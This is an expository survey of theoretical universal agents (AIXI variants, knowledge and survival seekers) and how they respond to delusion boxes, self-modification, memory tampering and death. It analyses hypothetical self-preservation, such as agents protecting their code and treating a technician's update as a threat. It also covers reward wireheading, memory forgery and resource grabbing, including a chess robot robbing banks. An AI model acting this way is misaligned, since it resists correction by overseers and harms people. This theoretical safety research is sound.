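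The difference grows with more time. Over ten steps, the Shannon agent can collect 20 bits from coins alone, and it would collect 1 bit less if it replaced a round of flips with the decisive test. It would run the test only if the result could lead it to a better source of noise. The information seeker gains less from repeating weak tests as it learns. The second test is worth 0.14 bits on average and later ones less, because its total gain can never exceed its initial 1 bit of uncertainty.

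However, the information seeker does not always prefer to learn sooner. If it has ten steps and values a bit of information equally at every step, it is indifferent between running the decisive test now and flipping a coin nine times first. A designer who wants it to learn quickly has to give it a horizon function that favors early gains.

One attraction of these agents, according to Aslanides, is that knowledge is objective once someone has chosen the set of hypotheses and the prior. The choice of prior matters a good deal. If the agent began 99 percent sure of one hypothesis, it would expect only 0.08 bits from the decisive test, while a more open-minded agent would value the same experiment more than ten times as highly.

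### A prior that misleads the entropy seeker

Programs that stop producing output can mislead an entropy seeker, as noise can. A universal agent considers some programs of this kind, so its prior leaves some probability that no further observation will arrive, and the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example of the trouble this can cause.

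In one example, an agent cares only about its next observation, gives equal weight to two environments, and can take action α or β. After α, the first environment outputs 0 with probability 0.1, and the second outputs 1 with probability 0.1. Otherwise, the environment ends without an output. After β, both environments output 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise end. The agent can learn which environment it is in only by taking α.

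The mixture gives each of the two outputs after α a probability of 0.05, and the single output after β a probability of 0.5. Adding up the Shannon terms for these outputs gives

$$\alpha:\;-2\times0.05\,\log_2 0.05\approx0.432\qquad\beta:\;-0.5\,\log_2 0.5=0.5$$

The agent chooses β and learns nothing about which environment it is in. The formula counts the chance that the environment ends as though it were uncertainty about the output.

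The remedy is to rescale the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1, a method named after Ray Solomonoff, who developed the theory of prediction that AIXI uses. The two outputs after α then have a probability of 1/2 each and are worth 1 bit, while the output after β is certain and worth 0 bits. Leike and Hutter use the rescaled mixture to define both agents, and they note that it predicts as well as the original. AIXI's own prior is not rescaled, so a designer who took Hutter's formula and changed only the utility could repeat this mistake without noticing.

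### What the theorems guarantee

Orseau proved in 2011 that the entropy seeker is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, with performance measured by the agent's own utility. Leike and Hutter state that this holds in all deterministic computable environments, and they report the same result for the information seeker. Aslanides claims more broadly that the information seeker has this property in "general environments", including noisy ones, but the narrower claim is safer to rely on.

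Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no reward agent can meet the strong standard relied on a reward hidden behind a long run of "down". A knowledge seeker gives up only time for other experiments by pressing "down". As it rules out hypotheses, it expects to learn less from those other experiments, until the long run of "down" is the most informative experiment left. The agent must look far enough ahead to plan such a run, which is one reason the result depends on the horizon function.

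In the more useful theorem, Orseau and colleagues show that the information seeker learns to predict the consequences even of actions it never takes, whereas AIXI can remain wrong about such actions forever. They define the information seeker for any countable set of hypotheses and any prior, and concentrate on the case that includes every computable environment, noisy or not.

The definition of expected gain helps to explain this result. The expected gain from any plan is a sum of terms that cannot be negative, one for each hypothesis, and one of those terms belongs to the true environment $\mu$. The term cannot be larger than the whole sum, and the whole sum cannot be larger than the gain from the best available plan. For every plan $\pi$ within the agent's horizon, therefore,

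$$\text{KL}(\mu^\pi\,\|\,\xi^\pi)\le\frac{\text{gain from the best plan}}{w(\mu)}$$

where $\mu^\pi$ and $\xi^\pi$ are the true environment's and the mixture's predictions of what the agent would observe if it followed $\pi$. Suppose the best plan promises only 0.001 bits and the true environment has a weight of 0.1. The mixture's predictions about any plan then differ from the truth by at most 0.01 bits, including plans the agent will never carry out. If the agent were badly wrong about some alternative, that alternative would be informative and the agent would have a reason to try it. The weight of the true environment almost surely does not sink towards zero, so the predictions improve as the best remaining gain shrinks.

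The entropy seeker has no comparable guarantee in a noisy world, because it can keep observing noise while leaving much better experiments untried. The information seeker's guarantee covers only what would happen from the agent's present situation, so it is of little use if the agent has already destroyed the things it might have studied. The theorem also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. This holds for a universal agent in any computable world, but it may not hold for a practical agent with a short list of hypotheses.

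Orseau and colleagues also show that the information seeker avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Its expected information gain is zero inside a trap where all remaining hypotheses predict the same observations. Suppose entering the trap would reveal 0.5 bits, while staying out would reveal 0.1 bits at each of the next 20 steps. An agent that looks 20 steps ahead stays out because it expects 2 bits outside, but an agent that looks only one step ahead enters because 0.5 bits is more than 0.1.

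This protection applies to traps that the agent already knows to be uninformative. A trap with uncertain contents is a harder problem, since the contents might be worth learning. An entropy seeker lacks the protection even against traps it knows to be uninformative. It may rank a sealed room with a television showing random static above every other place, even though it can't leave and learns nothing there.

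### How closely a computer could approach these agents

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal model is useless if an ordinary computer cannot approximate it. They require the model to be at least limit-computable, meaning that a procedure can converge on the right answer even if there is no way to confirm when it has reached it.

They prove that near-optimal versions of both knowledge seekers meet this requirement, provided the agent plans to a finite, computable horizon. A near-optimal agent falls short of the best possible value by no more than a margin the designer fixes in advance. The proof starts by estimating the mixture. A computer can run all programs side by side and add each program's weight to a total once that program has produced the observations in question. The total never decreases and converges to the right value. Ratios and logarithms of such estimates also converge to the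 right values, and so does the estimated value of each action.

Exactly optimal behavior is harder to compute because two actions may have the same value. Estimates cannot confirm a tie, however precise they become, so the computer may switch between the two actions forever. Allowing a margin of error solves this by making either action acceptable. For exactly optimal agents, the best bound Leike and Hutter found is one level higher in the hierarchy of uncomputable problems. Ordinary computers cannot solve some problems at that level, even in the limit. Leike and Hutter left open whether the bound can be lowered but expected that it cannot.

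The same two researchers had already shown that near-optimal versions of AIXI are limit-computable. Replacing reward with knowledge therefore does not make the ideal harder to approach in this theoretical sense, but it can require much more computation in practice. A reward agent reads its utility directly from the observation, while the information seeker must recalculate the entropy of all its weights at every simulated step. Aslanides found that this made his program's running time grow with the square of the number of hypotheses.

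### Experiments in a small maze

Orseau and colleagues tested the information seeker in various toy experiments and report that it behaved as expected. Aslanides later compared it with both entropy seekers in AIXIjs. As far as he knew, these were the first experiments to compare agents of this family with one another.

Each agent started in the top left corner of a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. One tile contained a dispenser that gave a reward with 75 percent probability at each step the agent spent there. The dispenser was the only source of randomness in the maze. The agents looked six steps ahead and estimated the value of each action from 600 sampled futures instead of calculating every possibility. They differed only in their utility function, which is one line of code. Each agent ran 50 times in the same maze, for 200 steps each time, and Aslanides recorded the share of reachable tiles it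 visited.

He gave the agents two kinds of beliefs. In one, each hypothesis placed the dispenser on a different tile, so finding the dispenser identified the true hypothesis. In the other, the agent had separate beliefs about every tile, so finding a dispenser on one tile revealed nothing about the rest. The table shows the average percentage of tiles visited, plus or minus one standard deviation.

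| Agent | Beliefs only about the dispenser's position | Separate beliefs about every tile |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Entropy-seeking, Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Entropy-seeking, Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

When the information seeker held separate beliefs about every tile, it visited more than 90 percent of the maze in 100 steps. It kept exploring after it found the dispenser because it still had something to learn.

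The results are less informative about exploration when the agents have beliefs only about the dispenser's position, because none of the three explored deliberately after finding it. The entropy seekers stayed on the dispenser because it was the only thing in the maze they could not predict. The information seeker had nothing left to learn, so all actions were worth zero to it, and it wandered at random because the program broke ties by chance. Aslanides attributes at least part of its lead to this wandering. The standard deviations are large because some agents came across the dispenser almost immediately, while others had seen most of the maze by the time they found it.

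The planning method probably explains more of the gap between the Square and Shannon agents than their goals do. The planner needs a maximum utility to balance its search, but Shannon utility has no maximum. If the assumed maximum is too low, the planner gives rare events too much weight, and the agent revisits empty tiles on the tiny chance that they contain a dispenser. If it is too high, the planner gives too little weight to the differences between actions. Square utility has a maximum, so it avoids both problems.

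Aslanides tested the television problem directly in a separate experiment by placing a noisy tile next to the agents' starting position. The tile produced uniformly random observations from a large set. Both entropy seekers stayed to watch it and stopped exploring, while the information seeker explored the maze normally. It could ignore the tile from the start because its hypotheses already described the tile as random.

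An information-seeking agent that had to discover the randomness for itself would watch for a while. If a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely at first, the first flip has 1 bit of entropy and an expected information gain of about 0.28 bits, because it gives evidence about the bias. After a hundred flips, the agent knows the bias fairly well, and the next flip has an expected gain of less than 0.01 bits, though its entropy may still be close to 1 bit. The agent therefore loses interest in noise gradually, at a rate that depends on how many patterns it considered possible.

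In the maze, both entropy seekers collected more reward than an AIXI-like agent with the same planner and the same beliefs about the dispenser's position, and this remains unexplained. The entropy seekers had an accidental advantage because the only source of noise was also the only source of reward, but Aslanides had expected the reward agent's score to be an upper limit for the others. He considered a software error and the possibility that the planner finds noise more easily than reward, but neither seemed plausible to him. The result was similar when the reward agent sampled 2,000 futures instead of 600. Something in the program apparently affects agents with different goals in different ways, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the qualitative result, which follows from the definitions.

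### Whether the agent ever finishes

An agent's uncertainty cannot fall below zero, so the information it can expect to gain over its life is at most the entropy of its prior. A prior over a hundred equally likely hypotheses has an entropy of about 6.6 bits. Once an agent with that prior has gained those bits, it has nothing left to learn and, like the agent in the maze, no reason to prefer one action to another.

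A universal prior, by contrast, has infinite entropy. Weights that add up to at most 1 can still have infinite entropy if they shrink slowly enough. For example, if the $n$th hypothesis in an endless list has a weight proportional to $1/(n\log^2 n)$, the weights have a finite sum. Entropy is the sum of each weight multiplied by the number of bits of surprise if that hypothesis turns out to be true, which is roughly $\log n$ here. The terms are then proportional to $1/(n\log n)$, and their sum grows without limit. A prior based on program length gives each hypothesis in such a list at least a fixed fraction of that weight, because a short program can store the number $n$ and look the hypothesis up, so its entropy is also infinite.

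An agent with this prior and an infinite lifetime may assign infinite expected value to several plans, and then it cannot choose between them. The theory avoids this problem by discounting later gains, using a prior with finite entropy, or stopping at a finite horizon, as Leike and Hutter do.

Expected information can be infinite even when each possible world contains only a finite amount to learn, because the agent is uncertain how complicated its world is. If a deterministic world has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, the total weight of surviving hypotheses can never fall below that, because the true one always survives. The agent's Shannon utilities in that world therefore never add up to more than 1,000 bits, however long it lives. In a noisy world, a similar limit applies to the extra bits that the mixture needs, on average, compared with the true environment. An entropy seeker in a noisy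 world has no such limit, because it can keep collecting 2 bits from every pair of coin flips.

A universal information seeker never quite finishes learning, even in a world with a finite amount to learn. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. The agent can reject it on Wednesday, but no evidence available now can eliminate the similar hypotheses for every later date. Each has a small weight, so the agent always expects to gain some information, though the amount becomes tiny.

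An agent with a millionth of a bit left to gain pursues it as consistently as it once pursued a thousand bits, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The definition sets no amount of knowledge that counts as enough, and the agent has no other goal.

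## Agents whose code can be changed, and the survival agent

An agent that never runs out of things to learn has a reason to keep running, but so far nothing could stop it. The delusion box changes what an agent observes, but not the program that chooses its actions. Ring and Orseau removed this protection in two steps. A companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), lets the agent rewrite its own code and lets the environment read that code. The main paper lets the environment rewrite the code as well, so the agent can "die", meaning it loses the code that pursues its goal.

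### Code as text, run by an outside machine

Both papers split the agent into its code and a machine that runs the code. The code has limited length, perhaps tens of kilobytes, and is part of the world. The machine is imaginary and outside the world. Nothing in the world can damage it, and it runs the code instantly, however much computation that takes. At each step, the code produces an action and the code for the next step.

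An agent that can replace its code has to predict what the replacement would do. In the planning formula, the candidate code chooses all later actions, and the current utility function scores the results. A reward agent therefore won't switch to code that ignores reward, because that code would get little reward. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that self-modification is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates its consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. Orseau and Ring's agents meet both conditions. Such an agent also never needs to change its code to act better, because it can work out what a better program would do and take the same action.

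This stops being true once the environment can read the agent's code, because the environment can then respond to the code itself. An agent can imitate another program's actions, but it gets no utility from doing so if the environment gives utility only to agents with different code from its own.

### The simpleton offer

In Orseau and Ring's Simpleton Gambit, a trusted scientist offers an operation that will make the patient happy forever and as intelligent as a stone, with a small risk that it will go wrong. In the formal version, the agent replaces its code with a "simpleton", a program that takes action 0 at every step and never changes again.

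The reward agent accepts if it considers the offer likely enough to be genuine. If a genuine offer gives a reward of 1 at every later step and the agent otherwise expects $r$ per step, the threshold probability is at most $1/(2-r)$, as for the delusion box. But a mistake loses far more reward than with the box, because a simpleton can't go back. Suppose an agent looks 100 steps ahead and expects 0.5 per step if it refuses. If a false offer leaves it with no reward at all, accepting is worth $100P$, where $P$ is the probability that the offer is genuine, and refusing is worth 50. The agent accepts only when $P$ is above 0.5, although it would try a delusion box at a probability of about 1 percent.

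No reward agent can choose correctly in every environment. If it always refuses, it loses the reward from genuine offers, and if it ever accepts, it may accept a false one and remain a simpleton with no reward. The usual standard of asymptotic optimality also fails here, because it compares an agent with the best agent in the same situation. An agent that becomes a simpleton on its first step counts as optimal, since every other simpleton does equally badly. Orseau and Ring looked for a replacement standard but found problems with each one they considered.

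The knowledge seeker also agrees to become a simpleton if the environment sends complicated observations to simpletons and simple ones to everyone else. It first learns whatever it can with its code intact. When almost nothing is left to learn that way, becoming a simpleton is the only action from which it expects to learn much more.

This result is odd, since a simpleton cannot understand anything it observes. The result follows from defining utility as $-\rho(h)$, which depends only on the history. Observations contradict hypotheses even if no one can work out which ones. The 2011 utility function therefore measures what a capable reader could learn from the agent's observations, rather than what the agent knows. The information-seeking agent of 2013 also computes its utility from the history, so its definition doesn't obviously help.

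A goal seeker accepts the offer if it has exhausted the other ways of reaching its goal and some environment would let a simpleton reach it. Orseau and Ring could not determine whether a prediction seeker would accept. A simpleton's future may be easy to predict, but by the time the agent knows its environment well enough to trust the offer, it may already predict well.

LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* states that a utility-maximizing agent would accept the offer because it brings the highest possible utility. That holds only if utility can increase when the code changes, and Orseau and Ring define one agent for which it can't.

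### The survival agent

The survival agent's utility depends on nothing except its code. If $c_0$ is the original code and $c_t$ is the code at step $t$, then

$$u_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c_t=c_0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The survival agent has the same horizon function as the reward agent. The simpleton offer is contradictory for the survival agent, because accepting it would reduce the agent's utility to zero.

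This definition of survival is stricter about code than the ordinary idea. The agent loses as much utility per step when one typing error in its code is corrected as when the whole program is deleted. But losing both arms doesn't reduce a robot's utility unless it makes a later change to the code more likely. If something deletes the code for one step and then restores it, the agent loses only 1 of a possible 100 units of utility over 100 steps.

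Ring and Orseau use the survival agent mainly as a basis for comparison. They ask which of the other agents end up behaving like it once the environment can rewrite their code, and they treat such behavior as a failure. They still recommend building a generally intelligent machine as a knowledge seeker rather than a survival agent.

They expect the survival agent to leave the delusion box alone in most environments, because it needs true information about what might change its code and the box provides none. But some environments might modify the code of any agent that does not use the box, and an optimal survival agent would use it there. The agent therefore avoids the box only to stay safe, and if it had found a secure place, it would have little reason to care whether its observations were true.

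The conclusion also depends on the agent receiving its current code separately from the output of the inner environment, which is all the box can alter. A real program would have to inspect itself, perhaps by computing a checksum of its own files. If the program could fake the checksum, a survival agent that judged its survival by the checksum would have the same problem as a goal seeker that judges its success by a picture of a bridge.

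### When survival discourages exploration

Understanding its environment helps a survival agent plan around dangers, but according to Statement 5, the agent will stop exploring in some environments. Ring and Orseau describe one with two actions. Action 1 is harmless, while action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step, after which the environment restores it. The deletion works like a negative reward, so Orseau's earlier argument about AIXI applies here too.

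Suppose the agent also thinks action 0 might open a shelter that would save it 20 steps of survival later. If there is no shelter, trying action 0 loses it one step. The action is therefore worth trying only while the probability of a shelter is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. Each deletion lowers the agent's estimate of that probability, and once it falls below 1/21, the agent never tries action 0 again. If the environment then changed so that action 0 did open a shelter, the agent would never find out. It can therefore fail even by its own standard, because it may give up information it needs to survive.

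### Does a reward agent become a survival agent?

In Statement 6, Ring and Orseau claim that an optimal reward agent with a delusion box is equivalent to an optimal survival agent. They argue for this in a special case where the agent's code can only be the original or a simpleton that always makes the box output 0. The true observation, including the true reward, must also fit into the part of the observation that the agent leaves unaltered, so that the agent can fake its reward and still watch for danger.

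As long as the reward agent has its original code, it programs the box to output a reward of 1. If the environment turns it into a simpleton, its reward is 0. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its original code survives, which is also when the survival agent's utility is 1. The two agents also look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave the same way in the limit, and they say that real reward agents could do so "under reasonable circumstances".

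This argument depends heavily on the assumption that only two programs are possible. If a third program kept the box at 1 but differed from the original in some other way, the reward agent would not resist becoming it, but the survival agent would. The simpleton offer separates the two agents even more clearly, since the reward agent gives up its code for enough reward. A reward agent protects its code only if the reward depends on it. If the box kept running its last program without further instructions, the agent could set the box to 1 and then die without losing any reward.

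A weaker version of the claim seems sound. A reward agent with a box has a strong reason to preserve whatever keeps the box running, and it has more to lose once it starts using the box. With 100 steps ahead and an ordinary reward of 0.5 per step, an agent that loses its code loses 50 in total reward before it starts using the box and 100 afterwards.

The goal seeker and the prediction seeker are in a worse position because their delusions replace information they may need to stay alive. Ring and Orseau expect the goal seeker either to find a safe state before using the delusion box or to pursue the real goal. If pursuing the goal is dangerous, the box becomes more attractive. The prediction seeker lives longer if it watches the world, but then it makes prediction errors.

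### The knowledge seeker needs more than survival

According to Statement 7, the knowledge seeker does not reduce to a survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue this for a simpler agent that receives utility 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. They assume that an agent with modified code observes only a predictable 0. The agent must therefore keep its original code to be surprised, but keeping it does not guarantee surprise. In a sealed, featureless room, a survival agent could collect a total utility of 100 over 100 steps, while the surprise seeker would collect almost none.

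The knowledge seeker must still prevent changes that would stop it from choosing its actions intelligently. Ring and Orseau write that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous", but they do not calculate how much more. The effect could be large, because an agent that expects to learn a great deal later has a great deal to lose.

This result differs from the companion paper's because of the assumption about the predictable 0. In the companion paper, the environment gave simpletons the most informative observations, so the knowledge seeker gave up its code. The agent protects its code or gives it up depending on which it expects will teach it more.

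| Agent | Would it become a simpleton for more utility? | What it does when the environment can rewrite its code |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes, if the offer is likely enough to be genuine | Uses the box and protects its code |
| Goal | Yes, for some goals | Finds safety and uses the box, or pursues the real goal |
| Prediction | Unclear | Wants the box but needs to watch for danger |
| Knowledge | Yes, if little else is left to learn | Protects its code and continues to investigate |
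| Survival | No | Protects its code and may stop exploring |

### Could a knowledge seeker learn the same thing twice?

Ring and Orseau recommend the knowledge seeker because knowledge seems impossible to fake. An agent that could alter itself might try to fake it by erasing its memory and making the same discoveries again.

Whether an agent can gain by forgetting what it learned or altering its prior depends on what its utility function scores. Suppose it scores the full true history, using the original prior. An agent that has narrowed four equally likely worlds down to two has gained 1 bit. If it forgets the result and repeats the experiment, the true history contains the same result twice and still leaves two worlds, so the agent gains nothing more. Altering the prior doesn't help either, because the agent judges that plan using its current prior. Everitt and colleagues identified this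 condition.

A practical program would probably compute its utility from the contents of its memory, so the exact formula would matter. If the score is the fall in uncertainty, forgetting a 1-bit fact lowers it by 1 bit and relearning the fact raises it by the same amount. If the score is the divergence of the new beliefs from the old, which is never negative, relearning the fact still adds 1 bit but forgetting it never lowers the score. Erasing memory breaks Bayes' rule, so the two scores no longer have the same average. An agent using the divergence score could collect at least 50 bits in 100 steps from a single 1-bit fact by resetting its memory every second step.

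In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), the agent's code stays fixed, but the environment can replace its memory with a false one. An agent that always acts the same way in the same situation can detect some false memories. It works out what it would have done after each observation in its memory, and if the memory contains a different action, the memory is false.

The environment can easily evade this check. It can let the history grow by ten steps, delete the last five, change the final observation that remains, and repeat. Every action in the record is one the agent would have taken, but the agent has forgotten half the steps it took. The environment can also observe how the agent reacts to different observations, and so learn more about the agent than it can detect.

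A reliable clock prevents this trick, because the record must then have one entry for each step that has passed. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can still deceive the prediction seeker and the reward agent without limit. In some environments, both agents eventually behave in ways a computer program can predict, so the environment can write a complete false history with the right actions in it. Orseau and Ring conclude that an environment can fool the knowledge seeker only finitely many times. If a program could always predict its actions, an environment could hide a difference between two worlds behind an action the agent never takes, and this would contradict the proof that the agent learns to tell them apart.

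They admit that they have not ruled out an environment that uses some simple transformation to turn an existing history into a different but consistent one, without predicting any actions. The argument also covers only deception by someone else. A knowledge seeker that wanted to falsify its own memory could work out which actions the false record needed, so being unpredictable to others would not stop it.

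A knowledge-seeking agent that could forge its own memory might well want to. When Orseau and Ring define an agent that knows its memory may be false, they make its utility a function of what its memory contains. They do not discuss what this would mean for a knowledge seeker, but it looks like a serious flaw. A long and complicated record contradicts most hypotheses whether or not it is true, so if the environment let the agent write such a record into its memory, the agent would get as much utility from the forgery as from real research. The claim that knowledge cannot be faked therefore holds only if the agent cannot alter the record, or if its utility function refers to what actually happened.

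Memory tampering also makes randomness useful. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state and rewards the agent only for acting differently from before. An agent that always acts the same way given the same memory never receives a reward, but one that chooses between two actions by flipping a coin receives a reward about half the time.

In all of these models, the machine that runs the code cannot be altered. Orseau and Ring later removed this protection too, in what they call Space-Time Embedded Intelligence, where the environment computes the agent. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the problem is then to find the initial contents of a block of memory that would lead to the most utility.

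### Death as missing probability

In the 2011 papers, an agent that loses its code keeps receiving observations. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death as the end of all observations. The probabilities that AIXI's prior assigns to the possible next observations sum to less than 1, and they interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the prior gives one observation a probability of 0.5 and the only other one 0.4, the estimated chance of death is 0.1.

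They prove that this kind of death has the same value as entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. The zero comes from the formula, which adds up rewards only for observations that arrive, and not from a value the designer entered.

The sign of the rewards therefore determines how the agent treats death. Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its true environment avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided another action has nonzero value. If all rewards are negative, such an agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Normally, subtracting the same number from every reward does not change an agent's choices.

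*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example of the effect when death is uncertain. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other gives a reward of 2, but half the time the environment ends before the reward arrives. The first step's reward has weight 1/2, the second's 1/4, and so on. Always taking the safe action has value 1 and always taking the dangerous one has value 2/3, so the agent prefers the safe action. If the designer subtracts 3 from both rewards, the values become −2 and −1/3, and the agent prefers the dangerous one.

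If death counts as 0, the 2011 knowledge seeker would rather die than observe anything, because its utility is negative for any observation that can occur. That utility is $-\rho(h)$ in Ring and Orseau's version and $-\xi(o)$ in the Square version. Shannon utility is never negative, so it does not make death attractive. Adding 1 to the Square utility at every step would remove the problem. So would using Leike and Hutter's rescaled mixture, which leaves no probability missing.

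AIXI does not know its true environment, and surviving makes it overconfident that it is safe. For example, it might start out giving equal probability to a safe world and an otherwise identical one that kills it with a probability of 10 percent at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it considers the safe world about eight times as likely, because it had only a 12 percent chance of living that long in the dangerous one. Only its own death would be evidence for the dangerous world, and it can never observe that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying converges to zero along the path it takes, even if the danger is real. The estimate need not fall for actions it never takes, so it may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it.

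They suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, so the designer wouldn't have to specify a forbidden action that the agent might learn to get around. They admit that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that giving it a relatively safe way to end its existence is a hard design problem. The device can also fail if the maximum reward is exactly 0, because an agent with a delusion box can then give itself 0 at every step and has no reason to prefer death.

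### Missing probability as ignorance

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also treats missing probability as death, and adds that it could represent a world that ends. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. A universal agent considers programs that stop producing output only because no algorithm can remove them all, and a program that stops may simply make no further predictions.

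One proposal treats the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent considers every way of distributing it among the possible continuations and uses the lowest expected utility that results. The Choquet integral, which extends the ordinary average to probabilities that do not add up, computes this minimum. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. The new value is then the same as AIXI's usual one, so the agent behaves as before.

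In the example with rewards of 1 and 2, the worst continuation now gives a reward of 1 at every step, so the dangerous action can never do worse than the safe one. Always taking it has value 4/3 instead of 2/3, so the agent now takes the action it previously avoided. Subtracting 3 from both rewards no longer affects its choice, because the values of both plans fall by 3, to −5/3 and −2. The agent is also no longer suicidal, because missing probability now counts as the lowest possible reward instead of a fixed zero. But if the missing probability did represent death, the agent would ignore a real danger.

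Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. Their framework covers Orseau's knowledge seekers and any other agent with a continuous utility function, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference to total utility. Someone who keeps the death interpretation must also assign a utility to histories that end. For example, the designer of a knowledge seeker would have to decide whether its discoveries still count after it dies.

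## Resources and self-protection as means to knowledge or survival

Neither the knowledge seeker nor the survival agent values energy, instruments or power over people for their own sake, but each might pursue them to gain knowledge or survive. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain drives, including those to protect themselves and acquire resources. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

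Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later statement from Omohundro's company, gives the example of a robot that only wants to play good chess. It needs computing power to choose its moves, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to do this early, so that it can use the resources for longer and take them before others do.

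The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed a more general version of the argument in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things that would raise their chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations. Lists of such things usually include survival and information, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains that neither takes away any of an agent's options. An agent that survives can still do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, but it can also act. An agent that receives free information can always ignore it.

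Most agents would therefore want knowledge and survival as means to something else. Each of the two agents here wants one of them as an end, and the other items on the list become means to it. A knowledge seeker can observe more with better instruments and more energy, and if it loses its code, it can no longer choose what to observe. A survival agent can use energy to build defenses, and it needs information about what might attack it.

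A universal agent has no reason to acquire computing power, because the machine that runs its code already has an unlimited amount. Any agent that people could build would want faster computers as well as instruments and energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, recount Marvin Minsky's speculation that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers.

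Ring and Orseau's other three agents have these drives too. A reward agent with a delusion box wants to keep the box running, so it needs resources for much the same purposes as a survival agent. Self-Aware Systems' *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) also lists a drive to protect the system that measures the agent's utility from corruption. The reward agent has an unusual form of this drive, because it corrupts the measurement its designers intended and then guards the box. The prediction seeker can use resources to keep its observations predictable. The goal seeker needs to succeed only once, and after that it has no further use for resources.

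### Building sensors before reading them

A simple illustration shows how much an agent can gain by acquiring equipment first. Suppose an agent starts with one sensor and has ten steps. At each step, it either reads its sensors, each of which reveals one new bit about the world, or doubles their number. If it reads at every step, it learns 10 bits. If it doubles $k$ times and then reads until the end, it learns

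$$(10-k)\,2^k$$

bits. Eight doublings leave it with 256 sensors and two readings, which give it 512 bits. (Nine doublings and one reading give the same.) For the first eight steps, this agent learns nothing, and an onlooker could easily mistake it for an agent whose goal is to own sensors.

Building more equipment helps a knowledge-seeking agent only if there is enough to learn. If the world contains just 10 unknown bits, more equipment doesn't increase the total the agent can learn, because it can find them all with ten readings from one sensor. An agent's total expected information gain cannot exceed its initial uncertainty, so a narrow prior also limits how much equipment is useful to it.

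Whether the agent should build before reading also depends on how heavily it discounts the future. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the agent does slightly better by reading from the start, even in a world with endless bits. With a milder discount, it may build even when there is little to learn. For example, if each step counts nine-tenths as much and only 10 bits exist, doubling its reading rate twice and then reading is worth about 7.5, compared with 6.5 for reading throughout, because the agent learns the same facts sooner. Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker counts its utility only at one distant step, so it loses nothing by postponing its readings.

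How much risk an agent accepts to get equipment depends on its utility function. Suppose an agent can learn 10 bits without building equipment, or try to build it and learn 512 bits if it succeeds but nothing if it fails. The Shannon agent and the information seeker both measure utility in bits, so they prefer to build as long as the chance of failure is below 98 percent.

Ring and Orseau's agent instead considers the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses. Ten bits reduce that weight from 1 to about 0.001, and 512 bits reduce it almost to zero. Building can raise the agent's utility by only about 0.001, while failure would reduce it by almost 1, so the agent builds only if the chance of failure is below about 0.1 percent. If building carries no risk, it builds as readily as the others.

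The formal models also limit how much equipment is useful. At each step, the agent receives one observation from a fixed set. If an observation consists of a million bits, the agent can expect to learn at most a million bits from it, however many telescopes supply the data. Beyond that point, more equipment helps only if it better selects what the agent observes.

### What safety is worth

A survival agent gets utility 1 for each step on which its code is unchanged, so it can raise its expected utility by protecting its code. With a 5 percent risk of permanently losing its code at each step, it has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 100 steps, and its expected utility over those steps is about 19. If it cuts the risk to 0.1 percent per step, its chance of survival rises to about 90 percent and its expected utility to about 95.

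The agent would run a large risk to get there. If it has one attempt to remove the source of the danger, and failure destroys the agent immediately, the attempt is worth making as long as its chance of failure is below 80 percent, because a 20 percent chance of 95 further steps is as good as 19 steps. The agent is much more cautious in safer surroundings. If the ordinary risk is only 0.5 percent per step, it can expect about 78 steps without the attempt, so it makes the attempt only if the chance of failure is below about 18 percent.

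A survival agent could remove a danger without destroying anything, by moving away, building a wall or coming to an agreement. But by this definition of survival, even a well-meaning technician who plans to update the agent's code is a threat, while one who keeps a backup and restores the original code after a fault is an asset. Whether the agent would rather have people around depends on whether it expects them to change its code or restore it, and on whether it could do the repairs without them.

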